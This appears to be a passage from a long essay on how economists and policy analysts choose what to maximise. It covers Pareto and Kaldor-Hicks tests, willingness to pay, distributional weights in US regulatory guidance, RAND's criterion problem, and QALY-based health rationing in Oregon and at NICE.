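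Some preferences concern other people's lives. *The Myth of Efficiency*, an essay by the economist Murray Rothbard, describes people who want everyone to live in the same conditions and wear the same shapeless blue garment. If a rule required this, lifting it would make them worse off by their own account, so it wouldn't be a Pareto improvement. Freeing slaves without paying their owners wouldn't be one either. Anyone who thinks these objections should count for nothing has to exclude them before applying the Pareto criterion, and excluding them is a judgement about ends.

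Majority rule would rank far more pairs than unanimity does. But suppose three voters are choosing between wells, a lake pipeline and rainwater tanks. The first ranks them wells, lake, tanks; the second lake, tanks, wells; and the third tanks, wells, lake. Two of the three prefer wells to the lake, two prefer the lake to tanks, and two prefer tanks to wells, so whatever the council picks, a majority prefers another option.

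The American economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. He considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent ranking. He required a rule to respect unanimous preferences and to order any two options using only how people rank those two. The only rules that meet these conditions copy the ranking of one person, a dictator. Bromley thinks economists concluded from this, probably against Arrow's intention, that markets were the only consistent way to choose. He replies that a market doesn't determine whether to ban a farm chemical or how liable a company should be for an oil spill. It reflects millions of separate purchases that people make under the rules already in place.

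Arrow's rules use only rankings, which don't indicate how much one person's gain matters compared with another's loss. Bromley reports that Hammond showed a rule can meet suitably modified versions of Arrow's conditions if it includes a certain kind of comparison between people. This solution therefore relies on the comparisons that economists had been trying to avoid.

### Could the winners pay the losers?

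Nearly every public project hurts someone, so a council that waited for Pareto improvements would build very little. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks suggested a weaker test. Kaldor counted a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate all the losers and still be better off. Hicks counted it as one if the losers could not afford to pay the winners to give it up. Economists now usually treat these as a single Kaldor-Hicks test, and call a change that passes it a potential Pareto improvement.

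Suppose a new road is worth £10 million to drivers and costs the people living beside it £6 million in noise and dirt. The drivers could pay the residents £6 million and still be £4 million better off, so the road passes the test. If they do pay, nobody loses and the road is an actual Pareto improvement. But the test doesn't require them to pay. If they don't, the residents are £6 million worse off, even though the drivers could have compensated them.

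According to Bromley, Kaldor wanted to separate production from distribution. Economists could say whether a change made it possible for everyone to be better off, and leave others to decide who should get what.

The two questions are hard to separate. In 1941 the economist Tibor Scitovsky showed that each of two policies can pass the test against the other. Suppose policy 1 brings Carla and Dan five trays of bread, and policy 2 brings them 18 sacks of coal. Carla gets 2.5 points of satisfaction from a tray and 1 point from a sack. Dan gets 3 points from a tray and 4 points from every seven sacks. Each uses a private scale, so we can't add Carla's points to Dan's.

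| | Carla's share | Dan's share | Carla's points | Dan's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1, as it would happen | 4 trays | 1 tray | 10 | 3 |
| Policy 1, shared out again | 2 trays | 3 trays | 5 | 9 |
| Policy 2, as it would happen | 4 sacks | 14 sacks | 4 | 8 |
| Policy 2, shared out again | 11 sacks | 7 sacks | 11 | 4 |

Under policy 1, Carla and Dan have (10, 3). Changing to policy 2 would give them (4, 8), so Dan would gain and Carla would lose. But Dan could then give Carla seven sacks, which would bring them to (11, 4). Both would be better off than under policy 1, so the change passes.

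Now suppose policy 2 has been in force for a year, so Carla and Dan have (4, 8), and someone proposes going back to policy 1, at (10, 3). Carla would gain and Dan would lose, but Carla could give Dan two trays, bringing them to (5, 9), which is better for both than (4, 8). The change back therefore passes the test too. A council that followed the test would keep switching between bread and coal forever and count every switch as an improvement.

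The reversal happens because Carla and Dan value the goods differently. A tray of bread is worth 5.25 sacks of coal to Dan and 2.5 sacks to Carla. Five trays therefore do more than 18 sacks to make Dan well off, but less to make Carla well off. Which policy offers more depends on who receives the goods, a question the test was meant to leave for later.

Valuing the bread and coal at market prices doesn't help. If Carla does nearly all the buying, a tray will sell for about 2.5 sacks, so policy 1 is worth 12.5 sacks and policy 2 is worth more, at 18. If Dan does nearly all the buying, a tray will sell for about 5.25 sacks, so policy 1 is worth a little over 26 sacks, more than policy 2. Bromley points out that, in general, nobody can know the value of production without knowing how income is distributed, because the distribution affects prices.

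Scitovsky proposed to call a change an improvement only if it passes the test and its reversal fails. This removes the contradiction between bread and coal by leaving the two unranked. But W. M. Gorman showed in 1955 that with several policies, even the double test can rank each one above the next and the last above the first.

Perhaps the test works better as a general rule for many projects than as a way of judging single ones. Suppose a council carries out a hundred projects, each of which gives half the residents £3 and costs the other half £1, with the halves drawn at random every time. The average resident ends up £100 better off, and almost everyone gains overall, despite losing about half the time. This is a good argument where losses fall at random, but if the council runs every new road past the same estate, its residents can lose every time. Wight similarly argues that the Kaldor-Hicks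 test is ethically acceptable only in a society with basic institutions of justice, transparency and accountability. He complains that textbooks tend to hide the issue, because they define efficiency in Pareto's sense, where nobody loses, and then discuss policies in which somebody loses.

### The dowager and the milk

Most economists who apply the test to real projects measure gains and losses by willingness to pay, the most money someone would give for something. Heyne defends this in his Econlib article as the only common measure that works on a large scale. Townspeople may disagree about what should stand on the corner of Fifth and Main, but the owner of the lot doesn't need to settle the argument between a florist, a restaurant and a petrol station, because she can take the highest bid. But nobody pays to use the city's streets or air, so nobody can tell whether Jack's wish for clean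 air outweighs Jill's wish for a quick drive to work.

Money can also serve ends that most people don't share. In the 1930s, hunters shot hawks as vermin on a mountain in Pennsylvania, until a small group who loved hawks bought the mountain and made it a sanctuary. Heyne thinks they might well have failed if they had first had to persuade the politicians and the public.

He then considers a well-known objection in which a rich dowager outbids the mother of an undernourished baby for scarce milk and washes her diamonds in it. Measured by money, the milk has gone to its most efficient use. Heyne finds the example strained because a market economy almost always has milk for both. He grants that efficiency isn't the highest good in life, but argues that the moral sense behind feeding the baby can't begin to settle the countless choices that hundreds of millions of people make every day. Without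 money prices, he says, the milk would never reach babies who live far from any cow.

This is a strong case for having prices, but it relies on judging them by how well they serve an end that nearly everyone shares, that babies should have milk. It doesn't show that clean diamonds matter more than a hungry baby when the dowager bids more. Suppose she bids £5 and the mother bids £2, which is all she has left for the week. If a neighbour gives the mother £10, she will bid up to £12 if she has to, and feeding the baby becomes the efficient use of the milk, even though both women want what they wanted before. Likewise, if the hunters had been richer, shooting hawks would have been the efficient use of the mountain.

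Bids also depend on who owns the thing in dispute. Suppose a dye works can save £5,000 a year by emptying its vats into a stream. The families downstream are poor and could raise at most £2,000 a year to keep the water clean, but if they owned the stream, they wouldn't let anyone foul it for less than £8,000 a year. If the dye works has the legal right to pollute, the families can't buy it out, so the dirty stream is efficient. The clean stream is efficient if the families have a right to clean water, because the dye works would save too little to buy them out. Lawmakers therefore can't decide who should own the stream by asking which use is worth more, because the answer depends on who owns it.

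The American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner went further than Heyne. In the late 1970s he argued that judges should decide cases to maximise society's wealth. By wealth he meant the value of everything in society, measured by what people would pay for things they don't own and what they would demand to part with things they do. Courts can estimate this better than they can estimate happiness, and Posner thought that a society that pursued wealth would also reward hard work and honesty.

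The philosopher Ronald Dworkin replied with an example in *Is Wealth a Value?* (1980). Derek is poor and ill. He owns a book that he loves, but would sell it for $2 because he needs medicine. Amartya is rich and would pay $3 for it on the off chance that he reads it some day. A tyrant takes the book from Derek, gives it to Amartya and pays Derek nothing. Wealth in Posner's sense has gone up by a dollar, but Dworkin thought that the world was plainly no better in any respect. His claim is stronger than the complaint about the dowager, because it denies that the extra dollar of wealth has any value for fairness to outweigh.

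Posner also appealed to consent. He argued that people have agreed to rules that make them richer on average, even if they lose under those rules today, just as someone who buys a losing lottery ticket has agreed to the risk. Dworkin answered that most of them never agreed to the rules and at best would have agreed if asked early enough. A man who would have sold a painting for £100 last week, before he learned that it was a masterpiece, isn't obliged to sell it at that price now.

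Rothbard, in the Mises Institute essay, asks why anyone should minimise social costs. An economist who says they should has taken an ethical position and owes an ethical argument for it. Rothbard also denies that there is a total social cost to minimise. He thinks a cost exists only in the mind of the person choosing, so nobody else can measure it or add it to another person's. A good swimmer could rescue a drowning man with little effort, but if the man is an old enemy, the swimmer may bear a great cost that no court could discover.

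He goes too far when he concludes that efficiency is a myth even for one person because nobody has perfect knowledge. Crusoe wastes 20 logs whether or not he notices. The idea of a least-cost plan still has meaning, though ignorance makes the plan hard to find. But his question about why anyone should minimise social costs would need an answer even if economists could measure them perfectly.

People can't express some ends through bids. Robbins points out on page 144 that nobody in a crowded city can buy freedom from infectious disease on their own, because one household that ignores the sanitary rules can infect the rest. Markets themselves need laws that no one can obtain by offering a price. Robbins also wrote on page 143 that "there is no penumbra of approbation round the theory of equilibrium", meaning that the theory alone doesn't show that a market is good, even when everyone in it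 has made every exchange they want.

The American economist Arnold Harberger accepted part of this, and proposed that economists keep to what they can agree on. Bromley quotes his comparison with a highway engineer, who can certify the drainage and the thickness of the base but has no professional opinion about the scenery. Harberger wanted economists, likewise, to certify efficiency and leave the distribution of income to others. Bromley replies that the choice of shrubs hardly affects how well a road drains, whereas every price the economist uses depends on the distribution of income. He also thinks that agreement among economists proves only that they share a belief.

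Bromley wants economists to say who gains and who loses from a policy, and how those people see it. For drinking water, he thinks officials need to know what each level of safety would involve, so that they can choose one through the political process. He doubts that they want to know what people would pay to avoid a given risk. Once the public has chosen, say, how far to reduce soil erosion, economists can advise on the cheapest way to do it. This is very close to what Robbins recommended, although Bromley thinks Robbins drew the line between ends and means too sharply.

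### How much is a pound worth, and to whom?

Analysts can also keep the sum and write the missing judgement into it. They multiply each person's gain or loss by a distributional weight, which says how much a pound counts when it goes to that person. A common formula is

weight = (reference income ÷ person's income)ᵉ

Here e sets how quickly the weight on a pound falls as income rises. If e is 0, every weight is 1, so a pound counts the same for everyone. If e is 1, a pound to someone with half the reference income has a weight of 2.

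Take the road again, and suppose that the drivers have incomes of £60,000 and the residents £20,000, with a reference income of £30,000.

| Value of e | Drivers' gain, weighted | Residents' loss, weighted | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £10 million | £6 million | +£4 million |
| 1 | £5 million | £9 million | −£4 million |

The road, the noise and the sums people would pay are the same in both rows. The result changes sign when e is just under a half, so anyone with a view about the road has, in effect, a view about e. An economist who says he uses no weights has also made a choice about e. He has set it at 0, which may be right.

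Economists can narrow the range of e by estimating it from how people insure themselves or save, which shows how much less an extra pound means to one person when she is richer. To use the same figure for a resident and a driver, they must also assume that two people with the same income get the same satisfaction from a pound. This is the convention Robbins described, and studies of insurance cannot establish it.

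Weights can require an analyst to approve wasteful schemes. With e at 1, a pound to a resident counts as much as three pounds to a driver, so the analyst would have to approve a scheme that took £3 from a driver, lost £1.90 on the way and delivered £1.10 to a resident. People who find this absurd can choose a lower e, or they can argue that the government should judge roads without weights and help the poor through taxes and benefits, which usually waste less. That alternative works only if the government actually provides the help. Bromley describes economists who say they can ignore distribution because politicians would have changed it if it were wrong, and observes that these economists do not trust politicians this way on any other subject. Harberger experimented with weights, was dissatisfied with the results, and concluded that the profession might reasonably stay with unweighted efficiency.

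United States government guidance briefly allowed federal agencies to weight benefits and costs by the incomes of the people affected. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees regulation for the president, introduced this option in November 2023 when it revised Circular A-4, its guidance on analysing proposed regulations. An executive order of 1993 requires agencies to analyse the regulations they propose (OMB 2023). According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the revision applied to proposed rules from 1 March 2024 and to the remaining final rules from 1 January 2025.

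In an executive order signed on 31 January 2025, President Trump told the budget office to revoke the 2023 circular and restore the version of 17 September 2003 (Federal Register, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, 2025). The office did so on 12 February. Susan Dudley, who had once run the part of the office that reviews regulations, called the revocation "the right thing to do" (E&E News, *Trump's 10-for-1 regs order jettisons rulemaking revamp*). In April the office's director, Vought, also revoked the 2023 edition of A-94, a companion circular on federal programmes, and restored the 1992 edition (*Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, 2025).

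The 2003 circular is still the guidance in force for regulations. The White House list of budget office memoranda shows no replacement up to 24 June 2026. The circular tells agencies to describe separately who bears the costs and who gets the benefits, so officials can take distribution into account, but they have to do the weighing themselves. The order of January 2025 also added a limit that concerns only costs, which an agency can meet without considering what any of the rules were for. Agencies must name ten existing regulations to repeal for every new one, and they had to bring the total added cost of new rules in the 2025 fiscal year well below zero, after counting the savings from repeals.

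Tax Law Center researchers Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant want the White House to exempt rules about taxes and benefits from its cost-benefit requirement because they think the analysis gives little useful guidance there. Speck (2026) reproduces part of their case in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*. The difficulty with an unweighted sum is that it gives the same result whichever group receives the money. If a rule moves $100 million from one group of taxpayers to another and costs $1 million to administer, the gain and the loss cancel out, leaving a net cost of $1 million.

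## How do analysts decide what to maximise, and how does the choice go wrong?

Money gives officials a common unit for adding up costs and benefits, whatever its faults, but many analysts start without one. When a general asks which bomber is best, or a health minister asks which treatments to pay for, someone has to decide what to count before calculating anything. Analysts can rarely measure the end itself, so they use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it.

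### Guns that rarely hit anything

Early in the Second World War, enemy aircraft were damaging many British merchant ships in the Mediterranean, and the British began to fit some of them with anti-aircraft guns. The guns were expensive and needed in many other places. The crews had little training and shot down the attacking plane in only about 4 per cent of attacks. On that evidence the guns looked like a waste, and people argued about them for nearly a year.

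The argument ended when analysts looked at the records again. They worked in operations research, a new field in which scientists used figures to help commanders make better use of the equipment they had. According to Naval Gazing's *OR in the Atlantic*, they realised they had been measuring the wrong thing. The guns were there to protect the ship, and gunfire can spoil a pilot's aim without hitting him. In level bombing attacks, a ship had a 25 per cent chance of sinking if its crew didn't fire and a 10 per cent chance if they did.

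In 100 such attacks, the gunners would bring down about four planes and save about 15 ships. This wasn't a controlled experiment, so the ships that fired may have had better crews or closer escorts. But the difference is large, and the navy kept the guns.

Analysts made a similar correction when they studied convoys, and concluded that cargo was safer in a large one. Large convoys had seemed to offer no protection because an attack sank about the same number of ships whatever the convoy's size. But if an attack sinks three ships, a convoy of 30 loses a tenth of its ships and a convoy of 60 loses a twentieth. Submarines found large convoys only slightly more easily than small ones, so the extra attacks did not cancel this advantage.

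Some equipment wasn't worth fitting when judged by the ships it saved. The Allies also fitted 590 merchant ships with nets to catch torpedoes. Analysts estimated that the nets had saved the equivalent of three and a half ships with their cargoes, but fitting them had cost about twice that. The nets also needed maintenance and slowed the ships. The analysts recommended fitting no more nets.

### The first test that springs to mind

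After the war, the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California, tried to use similar methods to advise the US Air Force on future weapons. This was harder because wartime analysts soon saw whether their advice worked, whereas the Air Force would have to keep a new bomber for 10 or 15 years (Watts, 2017, *Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments*).

In 1950 a RAND team under Edwin Paxson finished a huge study of bombers and atomic bombs. The team compared bombers by the damage they would do to Soviet war industry for a fixed cost and for each pound of aircraft lost. A turboprop was the best choice by both tests, but the Air Force, which wanted jets, rejected the advice.

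Six of RAND's own researchers also thought the tests were wrong. In *What Is the Best System?* (January 1951), they argued that anyone who maximises physical output per unit of one physical input will normally waste the other inputs. A planner who cares only about damage per pound of aircraft lost treats crews, fuel and bombs as free, much as a farm adviser who looks only at wheat per hectare treats labour and fertiliser as free. They wrote that the right test would need a social utility function, which nobody had or knew how to derive.

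RAND's economists used the term "criterion problem" for the difficulty of choosing a test to tell better plans from worse ones when nobody can measure what the plans are ultimately for. Charles Hitch, who ran RAND's economics division, complained in *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems* (1953) that analysts usually solved it by "assuming the first plausible payoff function which springs to mind" or, if several sprang to mind, by trying them all and compromising. He thought that an analyst who calculated correctly with the wrong criterion had answered the wrong question.

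His colleague Roland McKean illustrated the danger with a joke in *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research* (1953). A motorcycle policeman chasing a speeding car judges his own speed by how fast he is closing the gap. When the driver suddenly accelerates and disappears, the policeman concludes that his motorcycle has stopped and gets off to see what is wrong.

Even a firm that wants only profit has a criterion problem. Suppose it expects one policy to earn £5 million this year and £5 million next year, and another to earn £2 million and then £9 million. A third has equal chances of earning £30 million or losing £8 million. The firm can't choose the most profitable policy until its managers decide how much they mind waiting and risk.

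A firm can rarely forecast how each option will affect its profits. McKean imagines a maker of industrial machinery comparing ways to deliver spare parts. Its analysts can't trace each delivery system's effect on profits, so they look for the cheapest way to deliver within 48 hours. They may consider railways and trucks but forget air freight, or management may move the factory and make the answer useless. McKean concludes that some analyses of this kind may give worse results than tossing a coin.

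RAND did sometimes find a good criterion. In 1951 the Air Force wanted to know where to build bases overseas. Albert Wohlstetter, a consultant, and his colleagues eventually compared plans by whether enough bombers would survive a surprise Soviet attack to strike back. By this test, the bombers should stay in the United States and stop overseas only to refuel on the ground. Bombers based overseas were too easy to destroy, and refuelling in the air cost so much that the Air Force could have afforded only a far weaker force. Watts reports that the study saved about a billion dollars in construction. He stresses that the team found the test only by working on the problem for a long time, and he doubts that there is a general method for finding one.

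### The most lives at the least cost

People often say that they want the most gain at the least cost. Suppose a county has three plans for its ambulances.

| Plan | Yearly cost | Lives saved a year | Lives saved per £1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | £1 million | 10 | 10 |
| Medium | £3 million | 24 | 8 |
| Large | £6 million | 33 | 5.5 |

The large plan saves the most lives and the small plan costs the least, so no plan can meet the test of "the most lives at the least cost". McKean later listed such tests among common errors and called them "overdetermined". The county can properly ask which plan saves the most lives for £3 million, which is the medium one, or which is the cheapest that saves at least 30, which is the large one.

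Choosing the plan with the highest ratio gives a single answer, but only because lives are a common unit for the three plans. The ratio also doesn't reflect how much the county wants to do. It would be a good guide if the county could run the small plan in three places with the same success, saving 30 lives for £3 million. Usually the county can't, because the first ambulances go where they do most good.

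McKean's more extreme example compares two bombing systems. One would destroy 10 targets for $1 billion, and the other would destroy 200 targets for $50 billion, or only four per billion. McKean wrote that a country that chose the first system for its better ratio might "invite and lose a war inexpensively".

His preferred criterion was gains minus costs. If the county values saving a life at £250,000, the medium plan is best, with gains of £6 million and costs of £3 million. If it values saving a life at £1 million, the large plan is best, with a net gain of £27 million compared with £21 million for the medium plan. The large plan saves nine more lives than the medium plan for an extra £3 million, or about £333,000 each, so the county has to decide whether to pay that.

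Military planners usually have no accepted way to subtract aircraft lost from targets destroyed, so they tend to fix either the budget or the target and optimise the other. Hitch and McKean (1960), in *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age*, warned that analysts may set the fixed budget or target at the wrong size. The three other common errors they described were ignoring the absolute size of the gain or cost, neglecting effects on other operations, and using the wrong concept of gain or cost.

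The size of the budget is a question about ends. Some people set it by naming the most they will pay, and others by listing what the armed forces need. McKean (1961), in *Evaluating Alternative Expenditure Programs*, rejected both methods because setting a budget requires weighing what it buys against what it costs. He thought no analysis could find a size that every voter must accept, because people value the results differently and some are more willing to take risks than others.

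McKean did think that officials could make the choice easier to see. In its budget for 1958, the Air Force asked for $3.84 billion for "military personnel", divided into pay, clothing, food, travel and similar items. Nobody can say whether that amount is sensible without knowing what the personnel are for. He wanted budgets to group spending by mission, such as deterring an all-out war or fighting a limited one, even if this meant combining spending across the army, navy and air force.

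### A department against its firm

Large organisations divide decisions among departments, and each looks for the best plan within its own area. Hitch and McKean called this suboptimisation. It is unavoidable, since nobody can compare every use of a government's money at once, but a department can do well by its own test and still harm the organisation.

Suppose the delivery department in McKean's firm can send parts by rail for £100,000 a year or run its own trucks for £120,000. On the way back, the trucks could collect supplies and save the production department £30,000. Carrying advertising would be worth another £5,000 to the sales department. The trucks' net cost to the firm would be £85,000, but a delivery manager who looks only at her own budget will choose rail and waste £15,000.

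She can also get the costs wrong if the firm already owns the trucks. The price it paid for them no longer matters. If its only alternative is to sell them for £8,000, keeping them for deliveries costs £8,000. But if another department could use them instead of spending £20,000 on hiring trucks, the cost is £20,000, and she may not know that.

A production manager who minimises the cost of each part can do similar harm. Suppose he can make 1,000 parts at £8 each or 1,500 at £9 each, and the firm can sell them all at £12. He would make 1,000 parts for a profit of £4,000, when making 1,500 would earn £4,500. Government offices have no profits to check such tests against. McKean mentions offices that might judge themselves by licences granted per dollar or letters written per typist.

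The obvious remedy is to look at a larger part of the organisation. Hoag (1967), in *Increasing Returns in Military Production Functions*, discusses a new bomb that is more effective than the old one but much more expensive. Suppose 50 new bombs do the work of 100 old ones but cost £300,000 instead of £100,000. An analyst who looks only at the cost of bombs will reject them. But if a plane carries five bombs and each flight costs £50,000, the new bombs save ten flights, or £500,000. This is more than the extra £200,000 they cost, so the air force should buy them.

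Hoag saw no natural place to stop widening the analysis. With better bombs, an air force might redesign its planes, then its bases, and then reconsider how much to spend on the army and navy. Each step makes the test more relevant but the figures less reliable. He thought analysts should look for a scope that is neither too narrow nor too large to manage. The scope they choose can reverse the answer, as it does for the bombs.

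An organisation can sometimes use prices to make its parts take each other into account. McKean reports that the US Navy had begun to sell clothing, printing and sea transport to military units that used to get them free, so the users had to consider what else the money could buy. He thought this worked well for clothes, because soldiers who buy their uniforms from an allowance look after them. But if soldiers had to buy their rifles and hand grenades from the same allowance, they might not choose the weapons their generals want them to have.

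### Playgrounds and a bear

The American political scientist Herbert Simon had met the same difficulty in the 1930s. In his 1978 Nobel lecture, he recalled a student project on Milwaukee's playgrounds, which the school board and the city's public works department ran together. The two agencies seemed to agree on the programme's purpose but constantly quarrelled over how to divide spending between maintenance and play supervisors. He had learned from his economics books that they should move money between the two uses until the last dollar spent on each did equal good.

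They couldn't, because they had no common idea of what good a playground does. The public works administrator saw it as a green space in a crowded city, while the recreation administrator saw it as a place where children could play together with adult guidance. Like Anna and Ben, the two men could have agreed on the price of everything, from mowing the grass to hiring a supervisor, and still disagreed about how to spend the money.

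In *Administrative Behavior* (1947), Simon proposed a criterion of efficiency for public administrators. They should choose the plan that achieves their objectives most fully within a given budget, and the cheaper of two plans that achieve the same. Like Robbins, he held that efficiency is neutral about which goals to pursue. He distinguished the factual premises of a decision, which evidence can support or refute, from its value premises, which evidence can't. He thought that in a democracy the important value premises should come from the legislature.

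Dwight Waldo, another American political scientist, distrusted the importance his profession gave to efficiency. In *The Administrative State* (1948), he observed that a large rifle is more efficient than a bag of meal for killing a bear, but less efficient for keeping it alive. Simon could accept this without changing his view. But Waldo also thought that efficiency is useful mainly as an idea for routine tasks, and less useful the closer a decision comes to the purposes of government.

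In 1952 Waldo attacked Simon more directly, in an article on democratic administration. He argued that no decision is purely factual, because to decide is to choose between alternatives, and choosing brings in values. Simon replied in the same journal that the reasoning political theorists tolerated would fail an elementary course in logic. He said he had never claimed that any decision was free of values. Every decision has both factual and value premises, and his distinction was between the premises.

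Simon's claim was right as he stated it. When an official picks the cheaper of two ways to mow the same grass, someone's values are involved, but the claim that one way is cheaper doesn't depend on them. Waldo's worry is more convincing as a description of how offices work. Milwaukee's council could vote money for "playgrounds" without saying what they were for, which left two administrators to supply the value premise, and each thought his own was obvious.

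McKean accepted that this happens to analysts too. He wrote that nobody will hand an analyst suitable criteria "on a platter", so choosing them is part of the job. If neither analyst nor client can settle on one objective, he suggested following consumer magazines, which list the features of several televisions and let readers decide which features they care about, although somebody still has to choose which features to list.

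### The price of a year

In medicine and public safety, many people would accept saving lives as the end. In 1995 Tammy Tengs and six colleagues published *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness*, which compared what Americans paid to save a year of life in different ways. They collected published estimates for 587 measures, from vaccinations to controls on industrial chemicals, and converted them to 1993 dollars.

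Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion for each year of life. The median was $42,000. By type, the medians were:

| Type of measure | Median cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| Medical treatment and prevention | $19,000 |
| Preventing injuries | $48,000 |
| Controlling toxic substances | $2,800,000 |

If the only end is to save years of life, differences like these mean that people could save more years for the same money. Suppose a government spends $1 million on a programme that costs $20,000 per year of life saved, and another $1 million on one that costs $500,000. The first programme saves 50 years and the second saves two. If the cheaper programme can expand at the same cost per year, moving the second million there would raise the total from 52 years to 100.

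In 1996 Tengs and John Graham made this calculation for 185 of the measures. They estimated that the United States was spending about $21.4 billion a year on them and preventing about 56,700 early deaths. It could have prevented about 60,200 more by spending the same amount differently.

Some people used this figure to blame pollution rules for tens of thousands of deaths. Lisa Heinzerling and Frank Ackerman later objected that the government had never put most of the environmental measures in the data into force, so there was no spending on them to redirect towards saving lives. A limit on a toxic chemical may also prevent illnesses that don't kill and protect rivers and wildlife. The cost per year of life leaves out these benefits, so it understates the rule's value to anyone who wants them.

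Even "saving lives" can mean different ends, such as preventing the most deaths or saving the most years of life. Suppose one programme prevents the deaths of ten people aged 80 who would each live another five years, and another at the same cost prevents the deaths of two people aged 20 who would each live another 60. The first saves more lives, by ten to two, but the second saves more years, by 120 to 50. An analyst who chooses one measure is therefore also judging how to weigh the old against the young.

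### Teeth and ectopic pregnancies

Around the same time, the state of Oregon tried to rank almost all medical treatments by cost-effectiveness. It wanted to extend Medicaid, the public insurance programme for poor people, to everyone below the poverty line. To afford this, it planned to pay for treatments in order of priority until the money ran out. An official commission rated over 1,600 pairs of conditions and treatments and produced its first list in May 1990.

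For each pair, the commission estimated how much the treatment improved a patient's quality of life, on a scale from 0 for death to 1 for full health, and how many years the improvement lasted. It multiplied the two to get the benefit, then divided the cost by the benefit to get the rating. Treatments with lower ratings ranked higher on the list. David Hadorn's *Setting Health Care Priorities in Oregon* (1991) gives the figures for four treatments.

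| Treatment | Gain in quality | Years it lasts | Cost | Rating | Place on list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capping a tooth | 0.08 | 4 | $38.10 | 117.6 | 371 |
| Surgery for ectopic pregnancy | 0.71 | 48 | $4,015 | 117.8 | 372 |
| Splints for a painful jaw joint | 0.16 | 5 | $98.51 | 122.2 | 376 |
| Removing an inflamed appendix | 0.97 | 48 | $5,744 | 122.5 | 377 |

(The gains are rounded, so dividing gives slightly different ratings.) In an ectopic pregnancy, the embryo grows outside the womb, and the woman can bleed to death. The commission had ranked capping a tooth above treating this condition, and jaw splints above treating appendicitis. Few people could accept this, and the commission abandoned the list.

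The arithmetic is less absurd than it looks. For the price of one operation on an ectopic pregnancy, the state could cap about 105 teeth. Each cap gives a benefit of 0.08 × 4, or 0.32, so together they give about 34, the same as the operation. Most readers compared the woman with one dental patient instead of the 105 who could be treated for the same money. All four treatments were also in the top quarter of the list, so a state with a reasonable budget would have paid for them all.

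But many people would still save the woman rather than cap the 105 teeth. Hadorn attributed this to the rule of rescue, the duty people feel to save an identifiable person from death when they can. The commission's objective left out this duty. It treated a large benefit to one person as equal to many small benefits with the same total, however badly off each patient would be without treatment. Some of the commission's data were also crude, but even with perfect data, capping enough teeth would have counted for more than saving a life.

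For its next list, in 1991, the commission put treatments into 17 categories and ranked the categories by its own judgement. The top category was treatments that prevent death from a sudden illness and lead to full recovery. The commission then moved individual treatments by hand where their places seemed wrong. Cost had little influence on the result. The new list had 709 items, and the legislature agreed to pay for the first 587.

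In 1992 the federal government refused permission for the plan. The commission had based its quality scores partly on a telephone survey in which about 1,000 Oregonians rated various disabilities and symptoms, and federal officials thought this could discriminate against disabled people. Oregon revised its method, won approval in 1993 and started the programme in 1994.

### What counts as a better year

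Oregon measured benefit using a version of the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. One QALY is a year in full health, or two years in a condition that people rate as half as good. Analysts can use QALYs to compare a drug that prolongs life with one that relieves pain, which they couldn't do by counting years alone.

To rate a condition, researchers may ask people to imagine living with it for ten years and then dying. They ask how many years in full health would be just as good. If people say seven, the condition gets a weight of 0.7. A treatment that gives a patient ten extra years in that condition adds seven QALYs, and curing someone who would otherwise have had it for ten years adds three.

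In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) uses QALYs to advise the health service on new medicines. NICE (2026) explains that patients fill in a short health questionnaire, and a mathematical model called a value set turns the answers into one number. The questions cover mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. The value set ranks these ends because it fixes how much less pain would make up for being unable to wash or dress.

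The old value set used data from the early 1990s, and in April 2026 NICE began consulting on a new one. Suppose a treatment costs £75,000 and raises patients' weight from 0.5 to 0.8 for ten years. It adds three QALYs, at £25,000 each. If the public rates the untreated condition as less bad in a new survey, and its weight rises to 0.6, the same treatment adds only two QALYs, at £37,500 each, even though it is as effective as before.

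Maximising QALYs also ranks people's claims to treatment. Suppose two people each need a £150,000 operation to live another ten years. One will be in full health, while the other uses a wheelchair and has a condition with a weight of 0.6. The first operation adds ten QALYs at £15,000 each, and the second adds six at £25,000 each. If there is money for only one, someone who maximises QALYs will treat the first person. The British philosopher John Harris called this "double jeopardy" in 1987, because a person who already has a disability is also less likely to get life-saving treatment.

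Every way of weighting years of life puts some ends above others. Analysts could give everyone's years the same weight, but then a treatment that cured a disability without prolonging life would count for nothing. They could also count improvements in quality of life but ignore quality when a treatment saves lives. This treats people with and without a disability alike, but it is somewhat inconsistent when the same patient needs both kinds of help.

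Since 2022 NICE has been able to give more weight to severe conditions, multiplying the QALYs from a treatment by 1.2 or 1.7 if patients lose enough of their future health to the condition. This partly answers the objection to Oregon's first list, because a QALY for someone close to death can now count for more than a QALY for someone with a damaged tooth, though how much more is again a judgement about ends.

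### Thirty-five thousand pounds

NICE decides whether a medicine is worth its price by comparing the cost of each extra QALY with a threshold, which for many years was normally £20,000 to £30,000. In December 2025 the British government announced a rise as part of an agreement with the United States about medicines and tariffs. NICE (2026) confirmed in April that its committees were now using £25,000 to £35,000.

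If a new drug costs £64,000 more than the existing treatment and gives patients two more QALYs, it costs £32,000 per extra QALY. That is above the old range but within the new one. NICE expects the change to let it approve three to five more medicines or uses of medicines a year. It already recommended 91 per cent of those it evaluated, around 70 a year.

If the only end is to get the most QALYs from the health service's budget, the threshold should equal the budget's shadow price, which is what the service pays for its last QALY elsewhere. A medicine that costs more than this per QALY takes money from treatments that would have produced more QALYs. The health economist Rhiannon Tudor Edwards argues in *Why raising NHS spending on new drugs by 25% is the wrong decision* (2026) that the new threshold will have this effect. She puts the cost of the American deal at about £3 billion and cites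 University of York research suggesting that the same money could produce 618,000 QALYs if the service spent it on preventing illness, about three times as many as through treatment.

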